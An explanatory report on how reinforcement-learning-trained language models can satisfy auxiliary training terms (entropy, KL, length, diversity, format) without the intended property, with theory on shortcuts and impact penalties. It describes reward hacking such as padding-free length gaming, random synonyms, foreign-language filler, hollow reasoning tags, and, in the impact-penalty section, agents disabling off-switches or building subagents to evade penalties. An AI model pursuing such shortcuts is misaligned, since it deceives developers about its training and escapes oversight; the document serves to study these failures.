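# How Capable Learners Can Satisfy Auxiliary Training Terms Cheaply: Entropy Bonuses, KL Penalties, Length Penalties, Diversity Bonuses and Format Rewards

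## What auxiliary terms are and what it means to satisfy one cheaply

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring what it does and making the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Since OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022, it has been a standard late stage in building large language models, after the model has learned to predict text and imitate example answers. The main score, or task reward, might record whether a maths answer is correct, or it might be the rating of a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Developers usually add smaller bonuses and penalties to that score, called auxiliary terms, to shape how the model gets a high score. Examples include a penalty for long answers and a bonus for putting the reasoning in a set place.

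An auxiliary term is a formula over something easy to compute, which usually stands in for a property that is harder to compute. For example, developers may use a count of tokens (the word pieces that a model reads and writes) as a proxy for concise reasoning, or a distance between two texts as a proxy for a difference of ideas. When the proxy doesn't track the property, training can improve the number without changing the property. This raises the question of whether more capable models improve only the number more often, and whether people find it harder to notice when they do.

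### How the training works

The model in training is called the policy, and it defines a probability distribution over responses to a given prompt. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up in standard reinforcement learning terms. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, each action is the choice of the next token, and the reward normally arrives once, at the end of the response. In each iteration of a policy-gradient method, the policy samples some responses, a checker or reward model scores them, and an update to the policy's parameters makes the tokens of high-scoring responses more probable and those of low-scoring responses less so.

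Whether a response counts as high-scoring depends on what it is compared with. The common method today is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The trainer samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage, which determines how much the update raises or lowers that response's probability. If four responses earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64, and *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used groups of 16. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the model's answers become more like those the checker marked correct and less like the others.

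GRPO's division by the standard deviation matters for auxiliary terms. Suppose every response in a group is correct, and the reward is 1 minus a small constant times the response's length. Subtracting the mean removes the 1, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the constant, so the result depends only on relative length and is just as large however small the constant was. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, describe the same amplification for noisy rewards, where the division turns very small differences into differences of order one, and they omit the division for that reason. Under standard GRPO, a length term can therefore take over training on any prompt the policy always gets right, and a stronger policy has more such prompts. This conclusion comes from arithmetic rather than observation, but it is one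 way capability could matter.

### The combined objective

With all five of the usual auxiliary terms in place, training maximises

$$
J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(r(x,y_i)-\lambda\,|y_i|+\delta\,d(y_i,Y)+\varphi\,f(y_i)\Big)+\alpha\,H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]
$$

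The policy π_θ has parameters θ. The expectation is over prompts x from the training set and groups Y of n responses, y₁ to yₙ, that the policy samples for each prompt. The task reward is r. The length of response yᵢ in tokens is |yᵢ|, d is how much the response differs from the rest of its group, and f is 1 if the response has the required format and 0 if not. H is entropy, D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and π_ref is the reference model, an earlier, trusted version of the policy. The developers choose the nonnegative weights α, β, λ, δ and φ.

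Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

$$
H(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x))=-\sum_{y}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)
$$

Entropy is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. A policy that picks between two responses with equal probability has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and one that picks the first response 99% of the time has 0.06. A language model has too many possible responses to sum over, so trainers usually compute entropy token by token over the vocabulary, which is how Yang and colleagues define it.

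The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model:

$$
D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]
$$

The KL divergence is zero when the policy and the reference model agree, and it grows when the policy puts probability on responses that the reference model would rarely give. If the policy always gives the same response to a prompt, and the reference model gives that response one time in a thousand, the divergence on that prompt is 6.9 nats. *DeepSeekMath* adds this penalty directly to the loss, not to the reward, so the group normalisation does not affect it and β keeps its meaning.

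Most training recipes use only some of these terms. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), which trains a model to give varied answers, uses all of them except the entropy bonus. It combines a quality reward with a diversity bonus, a KL penalty, and penalties for length, wrong language and bad format. DeepSeek-AI trained its R1-Zero model with an accuracy reward, a format reward of equal weight and a KL penalty with a coefficient of just 0.001. The KL penalty has since become less common. In *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training, Lambert lists GLM-5 and the Kimi models from K2 to K3 among recent systems trained without one. He adds that in TMax, a recipe for terminal agents that he co-wrote, a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe set the KL coefficient to zero.

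| Term | Quantity computed | Intended property | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus | Randomness of the policy's token choices, in nats | Continued exploration of different ways to solve a problem | Random wording counts as much as a new approach |
| KL penalty | Average log-ratio of policy to reference probabilities, in nats | Keeping the reference model's good behaviour and limiting exploitation of the reward model | The number gives the size of the shift in probability, not which behaviour shifted or whether it was harmful |
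| Length penalty | Number of tokens in the response | Concise reasoning without padding | A necessary step and an idle one cost the same |
| Diversity bonus | Distance between responses to one prompt, by shared word sequences or by embeddings | Answers that differ in substance | Texts can differ on the metric and be the same answer |
| Format reward | Match with a required structure, such as reasoning between tags | Reasoning that people can find, read and check | The match does not depend on what stands between the tags |

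The gap between what an auxiliary term measures and what it is meant to encourage is easiest to see in the length penalty. In a simple version described in *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026), a wrong answer earns 0 and a correct one earns 1 minus a factor γ times its length. With γ at 0.0001, a correct answer of 2,000 tokens earns 0.8 and one of 6,000 earns 0.4. The reduction is the same whether the extra 4,000 tokens held a case analysis that the proof needed or a fourth re-check of the same sum. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) makes this its main objection to length penalties. *ERR+* (2026) adds that harder problems call for longer answers, so a flat penalty is heaviest on them. It therefore compares each response with the average length in its group, which corrects for difficulty but still measures only the number of tokens.

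Diversity metrics are more elaborate, but they also have gaps. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) points out that a bonus for average pairwise distance can reward a few widely separated clusters of near-duplicate responses. The paper instead scores the group with a determinant over the responses' embeddings (vectors that represent their meaning). This determinant falls towards zero when any two responses nearly coincide. *Forty Shades of Blue* uses the distance from each response to its nearest neighbour. Both measures are probably better than an average, but their quality is limited by that of the embedding model.

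DeepSeek-AI says the tags required by the format reward are meant to set the model's thought process apart so that people can interpret and analyse it. A pattern match cannot show that the text between the tags is the reasoning that led to the answer. Yang and colleagues warn of a similar problem with shaped rewards in general, where the model can learn to produce the transition words and logical markers of rigorous argument without the substance.

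### Cheap satisfaction

A policy satisfies an auxiliary term cheaply when it improves the term's measured value without a matching gain in the intended property, while losing little task reward. All three conditions are necessary, and an experiment by Li and colleagues comes close to meeting all three. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on competition maths and multiplied the reward for a correct answer by a diversity score. The score was the share of a response's four-token sequences that appeared in no other response in its group. It was meant to encourage varied solutions, but the policy often raised it by writing text in another language or adding remarks about how hard the problem was. A wrong answer earned zero regardless of its diversity, so this extra text could raise the reward only when the answer was correct.

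The results are consistent with this. Average accuracy on a single attempt over four benchmarks was 22.5%, against 23.4% for training with no diversity term, so task reward was about a point lower. Li and colleagues measure real variety by the chance that at least one of 128 attempts succeeds, which rose about a point, from 53.4% to 54.5%. With a classifier that judged whether two solutions were equivalent in meaning, that chance reached 61.0%.

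Cheap satisfaction is a matter of degree, however. On open-ended prompts, training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the word-sequence score did increase diversity somewhat, to 3.59 semantically distinct responses on a test of novelty, against 2.08 with no diversity term. Training with the meaning-based classifier raised the number to 5.49, although the two models had almost the same share of distinct four-word sequences, at 95.6% and 96.0%. The comparison somewhat favors the classifier, because Li and colleagues trained it on the same human annotations that underlie the novelty test.

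### What it is not

A badly tuned coefficient can look like cheap satisfaction. Yang and colleagues note that too small an entropy weight fails to stop the policy from collapsing onto a few outputs, and that too large a weight makes it excessively random. In the second case, the policy produces what the term measures but does worse on the task. *Think Right* (2025) reports such a case for length, where simply favouring shorter responses cut length drastically and reduced accuracy. The remedy was a softer reward. Retuning helps much less with cheap satisfaction, since a heavier weight on a word-sequence score produces more foreign-language text. According to Lambert, the first work to apply reinforcement learning from human feedback to language models adjusted the KL weight β automatically, raising it when the KL divergence was above a target and lowering it when below. Such a controller tunes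 the weight but doesn't narrow the gap between what the term measures and the property it is meant to encourage.

This section also covers faults in how a term combines with the task reward, although papers often call them "reward hacking". *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) compared a length reward given only to correct answers with one given to all answers. Under the second scheme, a short wrong answer and a long correct one earned similar amounts, which weakened the pressure to shorten correct answers, and outputs got longer. The paper calls this a form of reward hacking, but it is not cheap satisfaction, because the measured length got worse. Rewarding brevity in wrong answers can still allow cheap satisfaction. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) warns that Kimi k1.5, which used such a reward, could intensify exploitation of the reward.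 On a problem that the policy would fail anyway, giving up at once loses no task reward and still collects the length bonus.

Gaming the task reward concerns a different number from satisfying an auxiliary term. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, gives as typical examples verbose, confident answers that a reward model rates highly but users find no more helpful, and rare tokens that raise the score through a quirk of the reward model's training. DeepSeek-AI kept neural reward models out of its reasoning tasks because they are susceptible to such gaming, and in the last stage of R1 it used preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps. There is far more evidence about gaming the task reward than about auxiliary terms, but applying it to auxiliary terms is an extrapolation, because a reward model is a large learned network with unmapped errors, while a length penalty is one line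 of arithmetic. The KL penalty is hard to separate from the task reward because part of its purpose is to limit gaming of the reward model. A policy that exploits the reward model while its KL divergence stays low has both gamed the task reward and satisfied the KL penalty cheaply.

In other cases, an auxiliary term produces the property developers wanted but reduces task performance. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so when DeepSeek-AI trained R1, it added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the target language. The reasoning became more readable, and performance dropped slightly.

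None of this requires the model to intend anything, because the definition refers only to a measurement, a property and a task reward. If one response in a group drifts into another language and scores above the group's mean, the update makes that drift more likely, and after a few thousand repetitions it becomes a habit. Lambert contrasts over-optimisation with overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. In over-optimisation the model improves at the measured objective, even on new examples, but the measure is faulty. Words such as "hack" and "exploit" are shorthand for this process.

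### Two claims about capability

The worry about capable learners is that greater capability makes them satisfy auxiliary terms cheaply more often and makes this harder to detect. Either claim could be true without the other. A strong model might do it constantly but in obvious ways, such as writing a paragraph of Chinese in the middle of an English proof. It might also do it rarely but in ways only an expert would catch, such as adding a plausible re-check that doesn't verify anything.

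To test the first claim, a researcher would train models of different capability under the same terms and weights, and count how often the measured value improves without the property. To test the second, the researcher would take known cases and check how many a given reader or metric identifies. Counts include only the cases that somebody detected, so if the second claim is true, simple counts will understate the first. A useful test of frequency therefore needs a measure of the property that is independent of the training term, such as the success rate over 128 attempts in the work of Li and colleagues.

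The direction of the first claim is also unclear. Before training can reinforce a way of satisfying a term without the intended property, the policy has to find it, and a more capable policy presumably finds more of them. But a more capable policy can also produce the intended property more easily. For example, a model that can find a short proof doesn't need to fake brevity. Lambert lists bigger policy models among the remedies for over-optimisation, since they have more room to raise the reward while keeping the KL divergence small. This may be good if the reward is sound, but it may equally mean that the KL penalty restrains large models less. Apart from capability, the number of terms also matters. Yang and colleagues argue that every shaping term creates a new opportunity for exploitation. In *Forty Shades of Blue*, one auxiliary term led to three more, because the penalties for length,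 language and format exist largely to block superficial ways of raising the diversity score.

Four kinds of evidence bear on these two claims. Theory can show what an optimiser will do under stated assumptions, but not how often real training meets them. Controlled training runs can show that a term causes a behaviour by switching the term on and off with everything else fixed, but most have used small models. Developers' reports can show that a problem arises in full-scale systems, but they cover only what the developers noticed and chose to publish. Only comparisons across capability levels test either claim directly, and their value depends on which proxy for capability they used (model size, training time or a benchmark score) and on what else differed between the models.

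## Theory: why an optimiser takes the cheapest route to a term

An entropy bonus rewards random phrasing as well as new ways to solve a problem. Entropy is the easiest of the five terms to analyse because information theory gives an exact way to separate the two.

### Strategy and wording

Let Y be a response that the policy samples for some prompt, and let S be the strategy it follows, such as a proof by induction or a direct calculation. The text of a response fixes its strategy. The probability of a response y is therefore the probability of its strategy s times the probability of that exact text given the strategy, or p(y) = p(s) p(y|s). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and averaging −log p(y) over all responses gives the chain rule for entropy:

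$$
H(Y)=H(S)+H(Y\mid S)
$$

H(S) is the randomness in the choice of strategy, and H(Y|S) is the average randomness left in the wording once the strategy is fixed. The bonus multiplies the whole sum by α, so a nat of entropy in the wording raises the objective as much as a nat in the strategy. The identity also covers the token-by-token entropy that trainers compute. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (Shen, 2025) defines the bonus as a sum over tokens, which by the chain rule equals the entropy of the whole response.

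Suppose four strategies lead to the right answer. Choosing among them can supply at most ln 4, or 1.39 nats, of entropy. Suppose also that every response has ten places where either of two synonyms would do, such as "thus" and "hence". Choosing at random in two of those places supplies as much entropy as choosing evenly among all four strategies. Choosing at random in all ten supplies 10 ln 2, or 6.93 nats, and the answer stays just as correct.

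This alone doesn't make the bonus fail, because the policy can collect both amounts. If the four strategies earn the same task reward and allow the same wordings, the policy reaches the maximum of 8.32 nats only by using all four equally often. The random synonyms then do no harm. Problems start when the strategies earn different rewards. Among a given set of responses, the policy that maximises task reward plus α times entropy gives each one a probability proportional to exp(r/α). Suppose one strategy earns 0.9, the other three earn 0.5, and α is 0.05. The policy then uses the best strategy about 2,981 times as often as each of the others. Its strategy entropy is 0.01 nats, while its wording entropy is still 6.93. Someone watching the total would see 6.94 nats out of a possible 8.32, although the policy almost never uses three of its four strategies.

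The bonus can even reduce the variety of strategies. If all four strategies earn the same reward but only one has room for the ten synonym choices, that strategy can be written in 1,024 ways and each of the others in one. Total entropy is highest when probability is spread evenly over all 1,027 texts, which leaves a strategy entropy of 0.02 nats. Long solutions have more places to vary the wording, so an entropy bonus should favour them, other things being equal.

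Evidence from training is consistent with this account but doesn't prove it. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model under four entropy settings and measured the share of distinct five-word sequences in its responses. That share correlated closely with entropy, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. Changes in wording would produce this result, but so would changes in strategy, which also bring new word sequences. Yang and colleagues argue that a model with randomness in its token choices can still produce many variations on one high-level strategy. They describe a partial remedy, which is to apply the bonus only at high-entropy positions. Tokens that plan the next step have higher entropy than tokens that carry it out, so this should affect strategy more than a uniform bonus does.

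Random tokens also have a cost, and Shen derives an upper bound for it. One part of the bound shrinks as training converges. The other part remains, and in this report's symbols it is

$$
\alpha\left(T\ln|\mathcal{A}|-\ln|\mathcal{A}^*|\right)
$$

where T is the maximum length, |𝒜| is the size of the vocabulary and |𝒜*| is the number of optimal responses. The bracket is the entropy of completely random text minus the most entropy a policy can have while giving only optimal responses. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and a length of 1,000 tokens, random text has 11,513 nats, so even an α of 0.001 can put the bound far above a task reward that never exceeds 1. The bound therefore says little about the size of the loss, but it does identify what the loss depends on. In a toy problem with 100,000 actions, Shen found that the bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal and gave no gain when fewer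 than five were. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives a similar account for language models, where an entropy bonus suits tasks with many correct solutions and hurts on tasks with few.

Shen computes entropy over only the most probable tokens at each step. This removes the reward for nonsense but not for synonyms, because good synonyms are among those tokens.

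### The cheapest route for any term

The same reasoning applies to any auxiliary term. Suppose a change in behaviour improves the measured value by Δm and lowers the task reward by c. If the term has weight w, the change raises the objective whenever c/Δm, the task reward lost per unit of measured improvement, is less than w. Where two changes compete, the optimum favours the one with the lower ratio, regardless of whether it produces the property the term was intended to encourage.

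Suppose a length penalty of 0.0001 per token counts only the text between the reasoning tags. A policy that moves 500 tokens of working from there into the answer gains 0.05 and loses no task reward, though the response is as long as before. Cutting 500 tokens of padding gains the same 0.05, but the policy first has to learn which tokens are padding, and cutting the wrong ones can make correct answers wrong.

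Li and colleagues used a word-sequence score for diversity. Renaming a variable from x to t in a proof creates a new sequence everywhere the variable occurs, and the proof stays valid. Writing a different proof also creates new sequences, but that proof may be wrong.

The format reward alone gives a policy no reason to prefer putting its real working between the tags over putting a stock sentence there and doing the working afterwards. Both earn the full reward, and neither has to reduce accuracy. Which one training produces depends on the policy's initial behaviour and on the other terms. If a length penalty counts the tagged text, for example, the stock sentence scores higher. The KL penalty fits the same scheme, although there are theorems on how much reward a policy can gain for a given KL divergence in nats.

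The effect of a heavier weight depends on the measure. Entropy adds up across choices, so once a policy has used its ten synonym choices, a larger α can make it worthwhile to vary the strategy as well. The share of unique word sequences can't exceed 100%, so if a shortcut already reaches that limit, a real change of method can't increase the bonus, whatever the weight.

### Whether capability favours the shortcut

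The general argument that capability makes this worse starts from the set of policies a learner can reach. If a stronger learner can reach every policy that a weaker one can, plus some more, its best reachable policy scores at least as high on the total objective. Training may not find that policy, and even if it does, only the total is guaranteed to be at least as high. Either the task reward or the measured term can be lower if the other is high enough to compensate, and the total does not include the intended property.

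Capability also makes it easier to take the honest route, which is to produce the property the term stands for. The table gives invented figures for three learners under a term worth 0.30 to any policy that satisfies it, honestly or by a shortcut.

| Learner | Task reward, ignoring the term | Task reward, honest route | Task reward, shortcut | Best total | Route that gives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
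| Weak | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | Honest |
| Middle | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.85 | Shortcut |
| Strong | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.98 | Honest |

All three task rewards rise with capability, and so does the best total. The weak and strong learners have the intended property, but the middle one doesn't. The weak learner can't use the shortcut without ruining its answers, and the strong one is so good at the intended route that the shortcut no longer gives a higher total. The strong learner's result is fragile, since it would reverse if the shortcut figure were 0.69 instead of 0.65.

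The claim about frequency therefore follows only if, as learners get stronger, the shortcut loses less task reward than the intended route on a growing share of prompts, and training finds the shortcut on those prompts. This is plausible for shortcuts that take skill, such as fooling a good embedding model, but less so for random synonyms, which even a weak model can use without losing reward. In the entropy example, a stronger policy that did equally well with all four strategies would lose no reward by varying them, so the same bonus would raise its strategy entropy to the full 1.39 nats.

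The claim about detection needs different assumptions, because the objective doesn't reward shortcuts for being hard to notice. One possibility is that the extra shortcuts a stronger learner can find are subtler on average. Another is that developers add a penalty for each shortcut they notice, so only the ones they miss remain. In either case, the readers and metrics must also improve more slowly than the learner, which may not happen when developers can use strong models as readers.

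### Added rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

There is a class of added rewards for which none of this can happen, at least at the optimum. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied reward shaping, the practice of giving a learner extra rewards along the way to guide it. They assign each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add a reward for each move from s to s′:

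$$
F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)
$$

Here γ is the discount factor, which reduces the value of later rewards. Language-model training nearly always sets it to 1. Over a whole response, the potentials of the intermediate states cancel, leaving the potential of the final state minus that of the starting state. If every final state has potential zero, the total is −Φ of the prompt, which is the same for every response to that prompt. The extra reward can speed up learning, but it shifts every policy's score by the same amount, so the best policies do not change.

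Without the cancellation, a learner can collect shaping reward by going in circles. Randløv and Alstrøm's learner did this on a simulated bicycle, as Klassen (2016) describes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the paper. The learner gained reward for moving towards the goal and lost none for moving away. With a potential based on distance to the goal, the shaping rewards around each circle would have cancelled out.

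Ng and colleagues also prove a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, any other added reward can make a worse policy optimal in some environment, though it may be harmless in a particular one. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result by characterising all the reward transformations that preserve the optimal policies.

None of the five auxiliary terms is potential-based. A length penalty adds up to −λ times the length, which differs between responses. A potential-based version would subtract λ for each token and add the whole amount back at the end, so it would put no pressure on the final length. A response keeps its format reward, whereas potential-based shaping would take it back. A diversity bonus depends on the other responses in the group, which are not part of the state. Entropy and KL terms depend on the policy's probabilities, so the same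 token in the same place can receive different amounts under different policies.

Developers mostly intend these terms to change the optimal policy. They add a length penalty, for example, because they want the optimum to have shorter answers. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, describe shaping as a way to guide learning without substantially altering the optimal policy, and they list length and format rewards as examples. A learner could not game a term at the optimum if the term could never change the optimum, but such a term also could not produce the change developers want. Entropy is a partial exception, since exploration matters mainly during training. A developer can reduce α to zero towards the end, so that the final optimum depends only on the other terms.

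### Penalties and constraints

A policy will accept a fixed penalty when doing so gains more reward than the penalty takes away, whereas no amount of task reward can offset a hard constraint. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, illustrate the choice with an agent that has to make an omelette. A rule against ever making the starting state unreachable would forbid breaking the eggs, whatever the reward. With a penalty of the right size, the agent would break eggs to make the omelette but would not break a vase to save a few steps.

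Both forms are used for length. Yang and colleagues describe ThinkPrune, which gives zero reward to any response over a cutoff and lowers the cutoff over successive rounds. With a cutoff of 4,000 tokens, a correct answer of 4,001 tokens gets no reward, but the cutoff creates no pressure to choose 500 tokens over 3,900. A per-token penalty applies at every length. LEASH, another method in their survey, combines the two forms by automatically raising or lowering the penalty to keep responses near a target length, much as early controllers adjusted the KL weight. Shen's method adjusts the entropy coefficient in the same way to keep entropy within a band.

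By moving its working out of the counted text, a model can meet a length limit as easily as it can lower a length penalty. An automatic controller can make this worse, because it responds to the lower count by relaxing the pressure that might have led to shorter reasoning. Similarly, a model can keep its entropy inside Shen's band by choosing random synonyms.

Fixed penalties and constraints do differ in how much a policy gains by getting around them. Suppose a problem takes 6,000 tokens of reasoning. Under a 4,000-token cutoff, hiding 2,000 of them from the token count raises the reward from 0 to 1. Under a penalty of 0.0001 per token, hiding the same 2,000 gains 0.2, and hiding all 6,000 gains only 0.6. The policy can always accept a fixed penalty, so a shortcut gains it at most the size of that penalty. Under a constraint, the gain can be as large as the task reward that the policy would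 otherwise lose.

### Impact penalties

Researchers met the same problem earlier, with agents that act in a physical or simulated world. They wanted an agent to do its task without needless damage but couldn't list every kind of damage in advance. They therefore used an impact penalty, which reduces the agent's reward more the further the world moves from a baseline state.

Krakovna and colleagues measure the distance by what the agent can still bring about. The reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x is 1 if the agent is already there and decreases with the number of steps it needs. Their measure, relative reachability, is the average loss of reachability over all states, compared with a baseline state s′:

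$$
d(s;s')=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{z\in\mathcal{S}}\max\big(R(s';z)-R(s;z),\,0\big)
$$

The choice of baseline mattered as much as the choice of distance. One candidate is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline with a vase that breaks if it reaches the end of a conveyor belt. The agent earns its reward by taking the vase off the belt. In the baseline world the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the penalty continues for as long as the vase survives. The agent learned to take the vase off, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt, which they call offsetting. This is a very clear case of satisfying a term without serving its purpose, because the agent lowered its penalty and kept the full task reward while the vase still broke. The learner was a simple table of action values in a tiny grid,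 so finding this behaviour didn't require much capability.

Their fix compares each action with doing nothing for that one step, starting from the agent's current state. The penalty for each change applies once, when the agent makes it, and the agent gains nothing by undoing the change later.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use the same baseline with a broader measure, called attainable utility preservation. They pick a set of auxiliary reward functions Rᵢ, which can be random, and compute Q, the total reward the agent could get on each one after a given action. The penalty for action a in state s is

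$$
\mathrm{Penalty}(s,a)=\sum_i\big|Q_{R_i}(s,a)-Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|
$$

where ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The idea is that breaking things or seizing control changes the agent's ability to pursue many goals, including ones nobody wrote down. In one grid world, five random reward functions were enough to prevent the side effect. The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that disables its off-switch becomes more able to pursue almost anything.

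Turner and colleagues explicitly tested that the agent should have no incentive to reduce the measured penalty artificially. But the version that learned without a model of its environment still disabled the off-switch, because shutdown was two steps away and the penalty covered only one step ahead. In their worked example, with a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, disabling the switch incurs a penalty of 1. If the comparison were with actual shutdown, the penalty would be 250 at the discount factor they used. Simulating what follows from each action extends the comparison further ahead and restores the large penalty.

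Stuart Armstrong's objection in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* concerns a more capable agent, one that can build and program a second agent. In his grid world, a blue button gives the task reward, and the penalty depends on how easily the agent could reach a red button. The short corridor to the blue button passes close to the red one. To avoid any penalty, the agent itself must take a winding route of 28 turns. A subagent can go straight there in 9, so building one is faster if it takes fewer than 19 turns. The penalty stays at zero because it depends only on what the original agent could do, and that agent hasn't moved.

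The step-by-step baseline doesn't help, because doing nothing always has a penalty of zero. Once the subagent is running, the first agent can do nothing for ever. Armstrong argues more generally that these measures depend on what an agent could do in future, and that an agent can lower them by restricting its own future actions. For example, an agent that makes itself unable to turn can walk straight past the red button. This turns a limit on power into a much weaker limit on one particular use of power.

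Armstrong also argues directly from capability. With many auxiliary rewards, a subagent must satisfy many conditions at once to keep the penalty low. But a capable agent has more actions to choose from, so it can satisfy several conditions where a simple one could not. The penalty needn't reach zero, only fall below the alternative's. This is an existence argument, as Armstrong designed the subagents himself. He also assumed a world in which building one is possible and takes fairly few resources.

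The objection affects some impact penalties more than others. According to Armstrong, a subagent mostly neutralises attainable utility preservation but not relative reachability. Relative reachability penalises only losses, so an agent that builds a subagent must still keep its own ability to reach other states. A commenter on Armstrong's post replied that simple measures already work in complex environments. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, by Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, an agent with one random auxiliary reward completed its tasks and avoided many side effects in large worlds based on Conway's Game of Life. This supports the reply for ordinary side effects, but the objection is about agents that can build other agents.

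Another reply is to use the task reward itself as the auxiliary reward. The agent's ability to earn one is then the same as its ability to earn the other, so the two can't diverge as they did with the red and blue buttons. But this version gives up much of the original purpose, because breaking a vase that is irrelevant to the task no longer affects the penalty. It also still compares each action with doing nothing, so the penalty still vanishes once a subagent is at work and the first agent stands idle.

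## Theory: how much a KL penalty constrains a strong optimiser

The mathematics of the KL penalty is unusually complete because there is an exact formula for the best policy, which is the policy a good enough optimiser would find.

### The best policy under the penalty

For a single prompt, the policy maximises

$$
\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}
$$

subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the standard derivation. Add a Lagrange multiplier μ for the constraint and set the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero:

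$$
r(y)-\beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+1\right)+\mu=0
$$

Solving for π(y) gives

$$
\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)
$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The optimum is the reference distribution with each response reweighted by exp(r/β). An entropy bonus leads to the same formula without the reference probabilities.

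The weight grows very fast as β falls. Suppose the reference model gives one response a probability of 1 in 1,000, that response earns a reward of 1, and every other response earns 0. With β at 0.5, the best policy gives that response 0.7% of the time. With β at 0.1, it does so 96% of the time. With β at 0.001, the weight is e^1000, or about 10^434, and the response's probability under the reference model hardly matters. GRPO rescales rewards, so a GRPO coefficient doesn't translate directly into this β. Training starts at the reference model, and a weak optimiser may stop well short of the optimum, so in practice some of the restraint may come from the optimiser's weakness rather than the penalty.

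### What the penalty rules out

If the reference model gives a response zero probability, then so does every policy with a finite KL divergence from it, including the best policy. Giving that response any probability would make the divergence infinite. But a language model computes its probabilities with a function that never returns exactly zero, so strictly speaking every response is possible.

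For outcomes that are merely rare, the protection is a matter of degree. If an outcome has probability p under the reference model and q under the policy, the KL divergence is at least

$$
q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}
$$

If the reference model produces an outcome once in a million responses, a KL limit of 1 nat allows the policy to produce it in nearly 10% of responses, and a limit of 10 nats allows about 76%.

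### Rewards with heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies how much reward a policy can gain for a given KL divergence from the reference model. The measured reward is U = V + X, where V is the true utility of a response and X is the error in the reward. The gain depends on the tail of the reward's distribution over responses sampled from the reference model, because a rare response can matter a great deal if its reward is enormous. The tail is heavy if the probability of a reward above t eventually falls more slowly than every exponential e^(−at) with a > 0, and light otherwise.

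They prove that when the reward has a heavy tail, some policy reaches any given average reward at any KL divergence above zero. To prove this, they raise the total probability of rewards above a high threshold t, keeping relative probabilities the same among rewards above t and among those below it. The table shows the KL divergence when the policy gives the rewards above t a total probability of 10/t, which adds at least about 10 to the average reward.

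| Threshold t | New probability of a reward above t | KL divergence if P(reward > t) = 1/t² | KL divergence if P(reward > t) = e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.08 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.00015 nats | 10 nats |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.00000001 | 0.0000002 nats | 10 nats |

In the middle row, the reference model produces rewards above a million with probability 10⁻¹² in the heavy-tailed case. A policy that raises this to 10⁻⁵ makes such responses ten million times more likely, but they are still so rare that the average log-ratio stays tiny. With the exponential tail, the log-ratio for these responses is about a million nats, which is large enough to offset their rarity. The smallest KL divergence that raises the average reward by 10 in that case is 7.6 nats, reached by reweighting every response as in the formula for π*.

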